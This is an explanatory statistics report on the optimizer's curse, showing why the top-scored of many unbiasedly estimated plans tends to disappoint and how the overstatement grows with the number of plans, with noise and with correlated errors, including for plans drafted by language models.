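# The Optimizer's Curse When Choosing Among Many Evaluated Plans

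## Plans, true values and scores

When someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that option is, on average, worth less than its estimate. This statistical effect, called the optimizer's curse, occurs even if the individual estimates don't tend to be too high and everyone involved is careful and honest. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They worked in decision analysis, which calculates a value for each option open to a decision maker, such as an expected profit, and recommends the option with the highest value.

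### One manager, eight proposals

Suppose the operations manager of a delivery company asks her staff for ways to cut costs and receives eight proposals. One would relocate a depot, and another would replace the oldest vans. She can afford only one. An analyst studies each proposal and estimates its annual saving in thousands of dollars, and she chooses the proposal with the largest estimate.

Each proposal is a candidate plan, one of a set of plans that someone scores and compares. K is the number of candidate plans, so here K = 8. The analyst's figure for a plan is its score, V. A score can also come from a committee's marks out of ten or from a computer model, as long as the chooser ranks the plans by it. The plan with the highest score is the winner. A plan's true value, μ (mu), is what it is worth by the standard the manager cares about, and she does not know it when she chooses. The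 error is the score minus the true value. If relocating the depot would actually save 200 and the analyst writes 245, the error is +45.

Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. In their illustration, a company pays $50,000 for a study, while calculating the true value might cost millions. S. N. Tani had objected to the word "true" in 1978, arguing that such a value is subjective because it depends on what the decision maker knows. Smith and Winkler kept the word because it was already the standard term. Tani's objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, which requires only some fixed quantity for the score to estimate.

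A plan's true value also differs from its outcome. Suppose the manager relocates the depot and a hard winter reduces the saving to 170. That is 75 below the score of 245, with 45 due to the analyst's error and 30 to bad weather. Over many decisions, good and bad luck in the outcomes cancel out, so the average gap between outcome and score approaches the average gap between true value and score. Some researchers treat the realized outcome as the true value, which counts luck as part of the error and makes the errors larger.

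Suppose five equally competent analysts study the depot independently and score it 245, 215, 175, 160 and 205. Their errors are +45, +15, −25, −40 and +5, which sum to zero, so the scores average exactly 200 even though each one is wrong. A score is unbiased if, for any given plan, its error would average zero over an endless series of such studies, before any plan is selected. An unbiased score can therefore be wrong in every study. In practice the manager gets only one study and cannot tell how far off its score is.

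The standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures the typical size of the errors. It is the square root of the average squared error. For the five analysts, the squared errors are 2,025, 225, 625, 1,600 and 25. Their average is 900, so σ is 30. Two scoring methods can both be unbiased but have very different values of σ, as a quick guess and a year-long study might.

Most calculations about the curse assume, for convenience, that errors follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell-shaped curve in which small errors are common and large ones rapidly become rare. Its mean and standard deviation determine it completely. About 68% of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. With σ = 30, roughly one score in three misses the true value by more than 30, and one in twenty by more than 60. Real errors can have heavier tails, meaning that extreme misses occur far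 more often than they would under a normal distribution.

The plans' true values also vary. Their spread, τ (tau), is the standard deviation of true values across all the cost-cutting proposals this company's staff might produce. Suppose the average proposal saves 150, τ is 40, and the analyst's errors have a standard deviation of 30. The scores reflect both kinds of variation. When errors are independent of true values, the squares add: 40² + 30² = 2,500, so the scores have a standard deviation of 50. The manager can see this total variation, but with only eight scores she has little hope of working out how much comes from real differences between plans and how much from the analyst's mistakes.

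Scores are unbiased if E[V | μ] = μ, where E means the long-run average and the bar means "given", so the scores that a particular plan might receive average out to its true value. The definition starts from a true value, but the manager starts from a score and wants to know the true value behind it. Among all the plans that might score 245, the average true value is generally not 245. The definition also doesn't cover a plan that she picks because its score is high, which is the case that Smith and Winkler's proof addresses. The overstatement is the average amount by which the winner's score exceeds the winner's true value; Smith and Winkler call it expected disappointment.

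### Where the idea came from

The idea of the optimizer's curse began in corporate finance, before it had that name. In 1974 K. C. Brown published a two-page note in the *Journal of Finance* on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital investment projects. Later work built on it, and Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, explains that estimates for adopted projects will look overoptimistic because firms do not adopt the projects with low estimates. An auditor who reviews finished projects therefore sees a sample in which overestimates are overrepresented.

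Selection offers another possible explanation for a common complaint. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms, in which 80% felt that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of these, 37% thought the exaggeration was intentional and 36% attributed it to inexperience. The survey collected opinions and did not compare forecasts with results. But if the officers were thinking mostly of adopted projects, selection alone would have produced some of what they noticed, even if every forecaster was honest and experienced.

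Rasmusen wanted to explain why managers seem timid about new ideas. In his model, a boss knows the profitability of the present policy and has staff estimate that of several new ones, with errors that average zero. In one example, the present policy is worth 100 and new policies are worth 90 on average. The true values of new policies and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 15. The boss should then accept a new policy only if its estimated value is about 10% higher than the present policy's value. An outsider would think the boss too cautious, even though the boss is interpreting the estimates correctly.

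The organization theorists J. R. Harrison and J. G. March described the effect in "Decision making and postdecision surprises," published in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 1984. Postdecision surprise is the realized value of a choice minus its estimate, so it is negative when a choice turns out worse than forecast. Someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be negative on average. Smith and Winkler credit Brown, as well as Harrison and March, with noticing the effect without naming it.

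Their paper opens with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected net present value, which is its future returns less its costs, in today's money. The analysis looks fair to her, but she is still skeptical. They argue that she has reason to be, that decision analysts had not understood the optimizer's curse well, and that it may help to explain why executives distrust analyses in general. Their proposed remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", uses Bayes' rule to combine each score with what the chooser believed about the plan beforehand. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, retold the executive's case for general readers and added the example of a charity evaluator considering an intervention with an astronomically high estimated value.

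Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2005) had independently reached much the same result in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, a manuscript that appeared in print in 2007. They imagine two methods of teaching mathematics, each of which works better in some school districts than in others. A planner wants to know what national test scores would be if every district used its better method. The natural procedure is to try both methods on a sample of children in each district, keep the higher of the two average scores, and then average those across the country. This gives too high an estimate because the higher average in each district is a little more likely to have benefited from luck. The error tends upward in every district, so averaging over many districts does not remove it. The effect therefore occurs even with only two candidates per decision. They tested two corrections by simulation. One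 estimates the bias and subtracts it, and the other is a Bayesian model that uses data from each district to help estimate results in the others.

In a July blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) noted that that paper had been cited three times in about twenty years. He thinks Smith and Winkler wrote the better paper, mainly because they made a much stronger case that the problem matters. He says they treated one choice among many options with unequal uncertainty, while his team treated many two-way choices, and that both are cases of one general principle.

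The effect has several names. Economists often call it the "winner's curse", a term from auctions. When several oil companies bid for the same tract, the company that most overestimates the oil in it tends to win and overpay. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object, whereas in the optimizer's curse one chooser estimates the values of many, but the mathematics is similar enough that the auction term is used for both. Others call the effect selection bias or post-decision disappointment.

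### Where people score many plans at once

Investment analysis is still the standard setting. Firms and public bodies rank research projects, suppliers and building contractors by estimated value or cost, and picking the lowest estimated cost is equivalent to picking the highest estimated value. In *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) examined 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure made between 2000 and 2014, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. The chosen projects together cost $2.77 billion more than estimated. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö separated the effect of selection from systematic bias, meaning errors that do not average zero even before selection, and attributed only about 24% of the overrun to systematic bias. This split depends on a statistical model, because nobody learned what the rejected alternatives would have cost.

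Governments face the same problem when they compare programs. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) use the examples of choosing among job-training programs by estimated effect on earnings and among neighborhoods by estimated economic opportunity. They show that selection inflates the estimate for the chosen option and can also invalidate its usual confidence interval, the range an analyst reports to indicate how far off the estimate may be.

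Online experiments come closest to the textbook conditions. A web company can show twenty versions of a page to twenty random groups of visitors, record how many people in each group buy something and keep the version with the best figure. Random assignment makes each score nearly unbiased, and the number of visitors determines σ, which the company can calculate. The manager with eight proposals and a committee giving marks out of ten do not know how noisy their scores are.

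Computer programs that choose actions by estimated value are in the same position as the manager. Muehlhauser quotes the 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which already covers the optimizer's curse. Since then, language models have made candidate plans much quicker to produce. One request can yield fifty drafts of a research plan or a software design, which a person or a second model then ranks to choose the best-looking one. K stayed small when each proposal took an employee a week to write. Now the chooser can raise K at will, usually to get a better top score.

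People do not seem to correct for any of this unprompted. In four studies reported in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (*Psychological Science*), students and managers behaved as if they did not know that overestimating an option makes one more likely to choose it, and they were overoptimistic about the options they chose.

How much a chooser should correct depends partly on how the overstatement grows with the number of plans. This growth can be calculated exactly for a single set of independent, normally distributed errors. It is harder to know whether Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy works when people review plans written by AI systems. The remedy requires a distribution of true values and a distribution of errors, and Ben-Haim (2019) asks in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* where a chooser would get them. A firm with decades of comparable projects may be able to estimate them reasonably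 well. A reviewer looking at fifty plans from a model released last month has much less to go on, and can't assume that her errors average zero for such plans.

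## Why the highest-scored plan tends to disappoint

### The theorem and its proof

Smith and Winkler's theorem concerns K candidate plans with true values μ_1 to μ_K and scores V_1 to V_K. It rests on one assumption, which is that every score is unbiased given the true values of all the plans:

E[V_i | μ_1, …, μ_K] = μ_i for every plan i.

Someone then picks the plan with the highest score. Writing V_win and μ_win for the winner's score and true value, the theorem is:

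E[V_win − μ_win | μ_1, …, μ_K] ≥ 0.

So the average overstatement is never negative, whatever the plans are worth. The errors don't have to be normal, independent or equally large. The theorem also requires no prior, because it treats the true values as fixed and averages over the scores the plans might have received.

The proof compares the highest-scored plan with the truly best plan, which has score V_best and true value μ_best. The manager doesn't know which plan is truly best, but that is fixed before any scoring.

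1. V_win ≥ V_best, because the winner has the highest score.
2. μ_win ≤ μ_best, because no plan is worth more than the best one.
3. Therefore V_win − μ_win ≥ V_best − μ_best. In every single comparison, the winner's error is at least as large as the best plan's error.
4. The best plan's error averages zero, because its score is unbiased. The winner's error is never smaller, so it averages zero or more.

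The winner's score is biased even when every plan's score is unbiased. This confused a commenter on Gelman's post for a long while, because it seemed to break the rule that averaging a set of conditional averages gives the overall average. The rule still holds because the identity of the winner is itself random and depends partly on the errors in the scores.

A small example shows where the excess comes from. Suppose relocating the depot would save 200 and replacing the vans would save 190, and each plan's score is independently equally likely to be 30 too high or 30 too low.

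| Depot's score | Vans' score | Winner | Winner's error | Best plan's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 220 | Depot | +30 | +30 |
| 230 | 160 | Depot | +30 | +30 |
| 170 | 220 | Vans | +30 | −30 |
| 170 | 160 | Depot | −30 | −30 |

The depot's error averages zero over the four rows, and the winner's averages +15. The two differ only in the third row, where the depot's score is too low, the vans' score is too high, and the manager chooses the vans. Even when she correctly chooses the depot, the errors are +30, +30 and −30, an average of +10, because the depot is less likely to win when its score is too low.

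The steps of the proof also split the overstatement into two parts. The winner's error equals the best plan's error, plus the margin by which the winner outscored the best plan, plus the amount by which the winner is worth less than the best plan. The best plan's error averages out, which leaves:

overstatement = E[V_win − V_best] + E[μ_best − μ_win].

In the example, one of the four rows has a margin of 50 and a shortfall in value of 10. Averaged over the four rows, these come to 12.5 and 2.5, so the overstatement is 15.

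Neither part can be negative, so the overstatement is zero only if both parts are always zero. A blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), puts the condition as certainty that the best plan will win. If there is any chance that another plan will outscore it, the overstatement is strictly positive. (Exact ties are an exception, since a tied plan of equal value can win without any overstatement.)

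Errors shared by all the plans can meet this condition. Smith and Winkler mention rival ways of developing an oil field, whose scores may all depend on one estimate of the oil in the ground. If that estimate is too high, all the scores may rise together without changing order. Their example has two equally good plans, each equally likely to be scored too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one score is too high, so the winner's score is usually too high. If the errors always coincide, the chance falls to 50% and the winner's average error is zero. Real comparisons will often fall between these cases.

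Partly shared errors are normal when people compare machine-learning models, because they usually test every model on the same examples. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that, in this case too, the average winning score is at least the best model's true value, which is at least the winner's true value. The winning score therefore tends to be too high even as an estimate of what a perfect choice would have delivered. In the depot example, the winning scores average 212.5, while the best plan is worth 200 and the winners are worth 197.5 on average.

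De la Pena and colleagues also show that more testing reduces the problem. If one model is truly best, the average excess of the winning score over that model's true value approaches zero as the number of test examples grows. If all the models are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the test set halves it.

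### Three plans worth nothing

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which Smith and Winkler illustrate with three plans that are all worth exactly zero. The scores are unbiased and independent, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, so each score is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so the plan the manager chooses falls short of its score by 0.85 on average.

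The figure of 0.85 can be worked out by hand. The difference between two independent scores is normal with standard deviation √2, and its absolute value averages 2/√π, or about 1.13. For any three numbers, the distance from lowest to highest is half the sum of the three pairwise distances, so here it averages 3/√π, or about 1.69. By symmetry, the highest score is on average as far above zero as the lowest is below it, so the highest averages half of 1.69, or about 0.85.

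When three plans are equally good, the highest score overstates its plan's value by an average of 0.85σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scoring errors. This amount doesn't depend on what the plans are worth. If three proposals would each save 150 and σ is 30, the winner's score averages about 175. The winner's score is too low only when all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. The manager is therefore disappointed seven times out of eight, and even more often when choosing among more than three equally good plans.

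### When the plans differ

Smith and Winkler call equal true values "in a sense, the worst possible case." When all the plans are equally good, the winner is always the plan with the largest error, so its error is as large as it can be. If the plans differ in true value, one with a smaller error can win because it is better.

To measure how much this helps, Smith and Winkler gave the three plans true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and kept the standard deviation of the errors at 1, so Δ is the gap between neighboring plans in standard deviations. For an analyst whose errors have a standard deviation of 30, Δ = 1 could describe proposals that would save 120, 150 and 180.

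The overstatements printed for this experiment in 2006 are wrong. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them, Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction in February 2007 that traced the mistake to their simulation model. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's lecture notes from December 2019, which reproduce the original page. The table below gives both sets of figures for six values of Δ, and the chance that the best plan gets the highest score, which the 2006 paper reported correctly. The last column shows the average loss, meaning how much less the highest-scored plan is worth than the best plan. These losses are not in the correction but follow from the same normal model.

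| Gap Δ | Overstatement (corrected, 2007) | Overstatement (as printed, 2006) | Chance that the best plan wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 59% | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 83% | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% | 0.05 |

After the correction, the overstatement still falls as the plans move apart, but much more slowly than the printed figures indicate. A gap of one σ between neighboring plans removes a little over a third of the overstatement, not about three-quarters as printed. An overstatement of 0.54σ remains even though the best plan wins 73% of the time. For the proposals worth 120, 150 and 180, the winner's score is on average about 16 too high.

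Smith and Winkler did not describe the mistake in their simulation. The printed figures match, to within about 0.01, the average amount by which the winning score exceeds the true value of the best plan. At Δ = 1 this is 0.54 − 0.32 = 0.22. A simulation that subtracted the best plan's true value instead of the winner's would produce these numbers. A chooser should expect a disappointment equal to the corrected figure, which is the average amount by which the winning score exceeds the winner's own true value.

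### Overstatement, wrong choices and losses

Accounts of the optimizer's curse often fail to distinguish between an overstated score, a wrong choice and a loss. The score is overstated if the chosen plan is worth less than its score. The choice is wrong if another plan is worth more, and the loss is how much more the best plan is worth than the chosen one.

When the three plans are equally good, the overstatement is at its largest, but the manager loses nothing whichever one they choose. (The 33% in the table's first row is the chance that any particular plan gets the highest score.) This is why Gelman stresses that the curse is not a matter of bad decisions. The optimizer may be choosing as well as the evidence allows, and the mistake is to treat the winning score as a forecast.

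When the plans differ, the highest-scored one is sometimes not the best, but how often this happens is a poor measure of the average loss. At Δ = 1, the middle plan is chosen about 22% of the time, for a loss of 1, and the worst plan about 5% of the time, for a loss of 2, so the average loss is 0.32. Wrong choices are more frequent when the plans are closer together, but each one loses less. If the plans are far apart, the loss from a wrong choice is large but rarely occurs. The average loss is therefore largest in between, at about a third of σ when Δ is near 0.8. It can't exceed the overstatement, because it is one of the overstatement's two parts.

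If all the scores are equally reliable and the manager knows nothing else that separates the plans, the plan with the highest score is still her best choice. Correcting every score downward by the same amount would not change her pick. If some scores are less reliable than others, the plan with the highest score may not be the best choice. The overstatement hurts her when she uses the winning score for something other than ranking, such as setting next year's budget or deciding whether to adopt any plan at all.

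Suppose three proposals would each save 150 a year and cost 160 a year to run, so none is worth doing. With σ = 30, each score has a 63% chance of falling below 160, so all three fall below it only about 25% of the time. A planner who adopts the top-scored proposal whenever its score exceeds 160 will choose a losing plan about three times in four, even though each score is unbiased.

### Optimism bias, auctions and thresholds

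Optimism bias also leads to plans that do worse than forecast, but it doesn't depend on selection. Suppose the person who proposed relocating the depot also estimates the saving and tends to forget some of the moving costs. If she repeated the estimate many times, her figures might average 230 for a plan worth 200. That bias of 30 would exist even if hers were the only proposal, whereas the optimizer's curse arises only when there are at least two plans to choose from.

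The two effects can add up. If all eight scores in a comparison are 30 too high, their order is unchanged, and the winner's overstatement is 30 plus whatever selection adds. An auditor could separate the effects by checking plans picked at random, because optimism bias affects those plans too and selection does not. However, rejected plans rarely go ahead, so there is seldom an outcome to check. Training the analyst to remember moving costs would remove her bias, but the curse would remain as long as her scores had any independent error.

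The winner's curse in auctions, by contrast, does depend on selection. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class. He writes that the average bid will very probably be well below the value of the coins and the winning bid will be above it. Students as a group are cautious, so optimism bias can't explain the result. The jar goes to the highest bidder, who is likely to be one of the students who most overestimated its contents.

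The jar is statistically like the example of three equally good plans, since the estimates differ only through error. But the student pays his bid, so an overestimate can cost him money directly, whereas the manager doesn't pay the amount of the winning score and, with equal plans, could not have chosen better. The student also has rivals, and outbidding them is evidence that his estimate was too high, which is a reason to bid less in the first place. In the auction experiment of *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, the winner's curse became more common and more severe when the object's value was more uncertain and when there were more bidders. Those two factors correspond to σ and K.

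The same problem arises when a manager approves any plan whose score clears a fixed bar, even if she never compares plans. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) names this effect after "satisficing," which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose the manager receives one proposal a month and approves any that scores above 200. If every proposal is worth 180 and σ is 30, about a quarter will pass, with an average score of 218. The approved plans' scores are too high by an average of 38, although the errors average zero over all the proposals.

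Marks considers the satisficer's curse the most general of the three curses. The optimizer's curse fits within it, which is easy to see when errors are independent. A plan wins when its score exceeds a threshold, the highest score among its rivals. The threshold varies between comparisons, but a plan is always more likely to exceed it when the error in its score is high.

Someone who notices this pattern may wrongly conclude that the estimates are biased. In the model of *Naive Calibration* (2022), an entrepreneur sees results only for projects she accepted, and finds that their estimates were too high on average. Her estimates are accurate on average over all projects, and the gap comes from selection alone, but she treats it as a bias and raises her bar for accepting projects. The higher bar widens the gap among accepted projects, so she raises it again, and she ends up stricter than an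 entrepreneur who applies Bayes' rule to each estimate.

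## How the overstatement grows with the number of plans

When three plans are equally good, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85σ. The expected overstatement grows as more plans are scored, because each extra score is another chance for a large overestimate.

### Equally good plans

Suppose K plans have the same true value, and their scores have independent, normal errors with standard deviation σ. The plan with the largest error wins, so the overstatement is the average size of the largest of K errors:

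overstatement = σκ_K.

κ_K (kappa) is the average of the largest of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the manager's eight proposals, κ_8 is 1.42, and her analyst's σ is 30. If the proposals were all equally good, the winner's score would be about 1.42 × 30 ≈ 43 too high on average.

To calculate κ_K, note that the largest draw equals x when one draw equals x and the other K − 1 fall below it. Any of the K draws can be the one on top, so

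κ_K = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. There is no simple formula for the integral at large K, but a computer evaluates it easily. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives a short program and a list of results. His figures are for the average distance between the lowest and highest draws, which by symmetry is 2κ_K. For 100 draws the distance is 5.015, so κ_100 is 2.51. The table also includes √(2 ln K), a common approximation to κ_K in which ln is the natural logarithm.

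| Number of plans K | κ_K | √(2 ln K) | Overstatement if σ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 146 |

The overstatement keeps growing as plans are added, but more and more slowly. Going from 10 plans to 100 adds 0.97σ, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73σ. After K plans, the next one has one chance in K + 1 of getting the highest score. When it does, it usually beats the previous best by a small margin, because very large errors are rare under a normal distribution.

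The approximation √(2 ln K) estimates the score that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/K. The chance of exceeding x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/K gives x = √(2 ln K). This omits a factor of 1/(x√(2π)), which makes high draws rarer, so the result is too large, by 75% for three plans and 21% for a hundred. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean*, recommend against using this approximation unless the number of draws is "fantastically large". They suggest using the score that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.56/K. For 50 draws this gives 2.28, compared with an exact value of 2.25 and a √(2 ln K) of 2.80.

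The cruder formula still gives an upper limit. Nobel (2023) shows in the lecture notes *Gaussian Extreme Values* that the largest of K normal errors averages at most σ√(2 ln K), even if the errors are not independent. The standard argument starts with any positive number s. If M is the largest error, e^(sM) is at most the sum of e^(s × error) over all K errors. Each term in the sum averages e^(s²σ²/2), so e^(sM) averages at most K e^(s²σ²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upward, the average of M is at most (ln K)/s + sσ²/2. This limit is smallest when s = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K).

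The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the plans, so the same limit holds when the plans differ in value. With 1,000 plans and normal errors, the expected overstatement is at most 3.72σ.

### Plans that differ in value

If the plans are equally good, collecting more of them only increases the overstatement. When true values vary, a larger set of plans is also likely to contain better ones. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean m and spread τ. Suppose also that the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, and are independent of the true values and of each other. We can then derive the winner's average score and average true value in four steps.

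1. A score is a true value plus an independent error, so scores are normal with mean m and standard deviation √(τ² + σ²). The highest of K scores therefore averages m + κ_K√(τ² + σ²).
2. Let w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), and write each plan's true value as m + w(V − m) plus a remainder.
3. The covariance between true value and score is τ², and the variance of the score is τ² + σ². With this choice of w, the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. Since everything is normal, it is also independent of the score.
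4. The manager chooses by looking only at scores, so her choice doesn't depend on the remainders. The winner's remainder averages zero, like any other plan's.

The winner's true value therefore averages m + wκ_K√(τ² + σ²). The share w of its score's distance above the mean is real, and the rest is overstatement:

real gain = κ_K τ²/√(τ² + σ²)

overstatement = κ_K σ²/√(τ² + σ²)

The real gain is how much more the winner is worth than the average plan. In the manager's company, proposals save 150 on average, τ is 40 and σ is 30, so w is 0.64. With eight proposals, the highest score averages about 221 and the winner's true value averages about 196. The overstatement averages about 26, compared with 43 if all eight proposals were equally good.

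The next table uses τ = σ = 1, so the plans' true values vary as much as the scoring errors do. All figures are distances above the average plan. The last column gives the true value of the best plan in the set, which a chooser with perfect scores would pick.

| Number of plans K | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement | Best plan's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
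| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

In this model, increasing the number of plans K improves the chosen plan on average but also increases the overstatement of its value. The ratio of real gain to overstatement stays at τ² to σ². Going from ten plans to a thousand raises the winner's score by 2.40, and half of that increase is real.

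The gap between the highest-scored plan and the best plan also grows, from 0.45 with ten plans to 0.95 with a thousand. Gwern points out in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that when two measures are imperfectly correlated, the candidate who is highest on one becomes less likely to be highest on the other as the number of candidates grows. In a very large set, the highest-scored plan is almost certainly not the best, although it is still very good.

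Plant and animal breeders use the same relation, which Hu and Tang (2026) identify in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* as the breeder's equation, R = h²S. If a farmer breeds only from the cows that give the most milk, S is how far those cows' yield exceeds the herd average, and R is how far their daughters' yield exceeds it. The heritability h² corresponds to w and is the share of the variation in yield that parents pass on.

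The weight w is also the square of the correlation between scores and true values. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) uses this form for scientific papers, treating a paper's citation score as its scientific value plus independent noise. If citations and value had a correlation of 0.5, only a quarter of a highly cited paper's lead over the average paper would be real. The paper also derives a formula for how much true values vary among papers with the same score. By that formula, a winner among the table's ten plans with the average winning score of 2.18 has an expected true value of 1.09, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and only about a 6% chance of being worth at least its score.

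The formula for w does not include K, so in the normal model a plan that scores 2.18 above the mean has an expected true value 1.09 above it, whether it was the best of ten plans or the only one. A larger K increases the expected overstatement because it makes a high winning score more likely.

### More plans or better scores

An analyst with a limited budget can study more plans or study each plan more carefully. Suppose again that τ = σ = 1, and that averaging four independent studies of a plan halves σ. Forty studies could cover 40 plans once each or 10 plans four times each.

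| Use of forty studies | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 plans, one study each | 3.06 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 10 plans, four studies each | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |

Covering 40 plans gives a slightly better choice than covering 10, provided that writing the extra plans takes no extra resources, but covering 10 gives a much better forecast, with an overstatement less than a quarter as large. The manager might prefer the wider search if she only wants to find a good plan, and the more careful one if next year's budget depends on the chosen plan's estimate.

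This comparison and the fixed ratio both assume that true values and errors are normal and that every score has the same σ. If some scores are noisier than others, or if errors have heavy tails, a larger K can lead to a worse choice.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a case where the fixed ratio did not hold. They had a language model write many answers to a prompt, up to 60,000 in one experiment, and kept the answer with the highest score from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. They used a larger reward model's scores as the true values. The chosen answer's true value rose with its score at first and then fell, whereas it would have kept rising if independent normal noise had been the only problem. They concluded that either the noise did not fit the assumptions or some other effect was involved.

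### Errors that the plans share

The calculations so far assume independent errors, but scores in one comparison often share an error, for example when the analyst uses the same wrong fuel price for all eight proposals.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two plans. For positive ρ, each error is the sum of a part that all the plans share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect which plan wins, and it averages zero. Only the plans' own errors contribute to the overstatement, and their standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). For equally good plans:

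overstatement = σκ_K√(1 − ρ).

When the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.5, the overstatement is 71% of what independent errors would produce. When ρ is 0.9, it is 32%. For the manager's eight equally good proposals, a correlation of 0.75 would halve the overstatement, from 43 to 21.

A shared error also helps when plans differ in value, because less of the difference between scores is noise. Hu and Tang's version of the normal model covers this case. In this report's notation, the formulas for real gain and overstatement still hold if (1 − ρ)σ² replaces σ². With τ = σ = 1, ten plans and ρ = 0.5, the real gain rises from 1.09 to 1.26 and the overstatement falls from 1.09 to 0.63.

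However, the shared error stays in the winning score. The manager might choose the right proposal and still be far off about its value because the assumed fuel price was wrong. If the shared error does not average to zero, it adds to the overstatement as optimism bias does, and comparing the plans with each other won't reveal it.

Hu and Tang measured how much error candidates share in one kind of comparison. In their experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Each round, it produces four rewrites, and a program compares each one with the current instructions on the same questions. If the current instructions happen to do unusually badly on those questions, all four rewrites look better than they are. Unshared error made up about 44% to 60% of the error variance. This puts ρ at about 0.4 to 0.56, so the shared error would reduce the overstatement among equally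 good rewrites by about a quarter to a third.

Errors can also be negatively correlated, which Smith and Winkler expected to make the overstatement larger. Errors could be negatively correlated if a committee has 100 points to divide among the plans, because giving one plan too many leaves too few for the others. With two equally good plans, ρ would be −1 and the overstatement would be 0.80σ, compared with 0.56σ for independent errors. The effect shrinks quickly as plans are added, because many errors can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. With eight plans, a fixed total raises the overstatement by only about 7%.

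### Near-duplicate drafts

Fifty drafts from one language model may be versions of much the same plan. The number of plans they effectively count as depends on whether they have similar true values, similar errors, or both.

When the plans' errors are positively correlated, the overstatement is the same as for a smaller number of plans with independent errors. For fifty equally good plans whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement is 1.59σ, about the same as for eleven plans with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.9, the overstatement for fifty plans is smaller than for three plans with independent errors.

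Drafts can also have nearly the same true value but independent errors. A reviewer who reads ten rewordings of one plan on ten different days may give them ten different marks, because her mood and what she has just read affect her marking. The highest mark will be too high by 1.54σ on average, and she will gain almost nothing by choosing that draft over the others. The table compares several sets of ten drafts, again with τ = σ = 1.

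| Ten drafts | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different plans, independent errors | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Ten different plans, errors with correlation 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Five different plans, each appearing twice with the same score | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| One plan in ten wordings, independent errors | 0 | 1.54 |
| One plan in ten wordings, all with the same score | 0 | 0 |

Reworded copies of a plan add to the overstatement only when small differences in wording change the score. Each copy then counts as a new plan, and the highest score goes to the wording that the scoring program happens to overrate most.

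Most sets of drafts will fall between these cases, with small but real differences. Suppose the manager asks a model for 50 drafts of a cost-cutting plan, and their true values have a spread of only 10, while σ is still 30. Then w is 0.1. The highest score averages 71 above the mean, but the winner is worth only 7 more than the average draft. With 1,000 drafts, the real gain rises to about 10. Her staff's eight proposals, with a spread of 40, gave a real gain of about 46. Drafts that differ more in what they propose will probably help her more than a larger number of similar ones.

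### Revising one plan against a scorer

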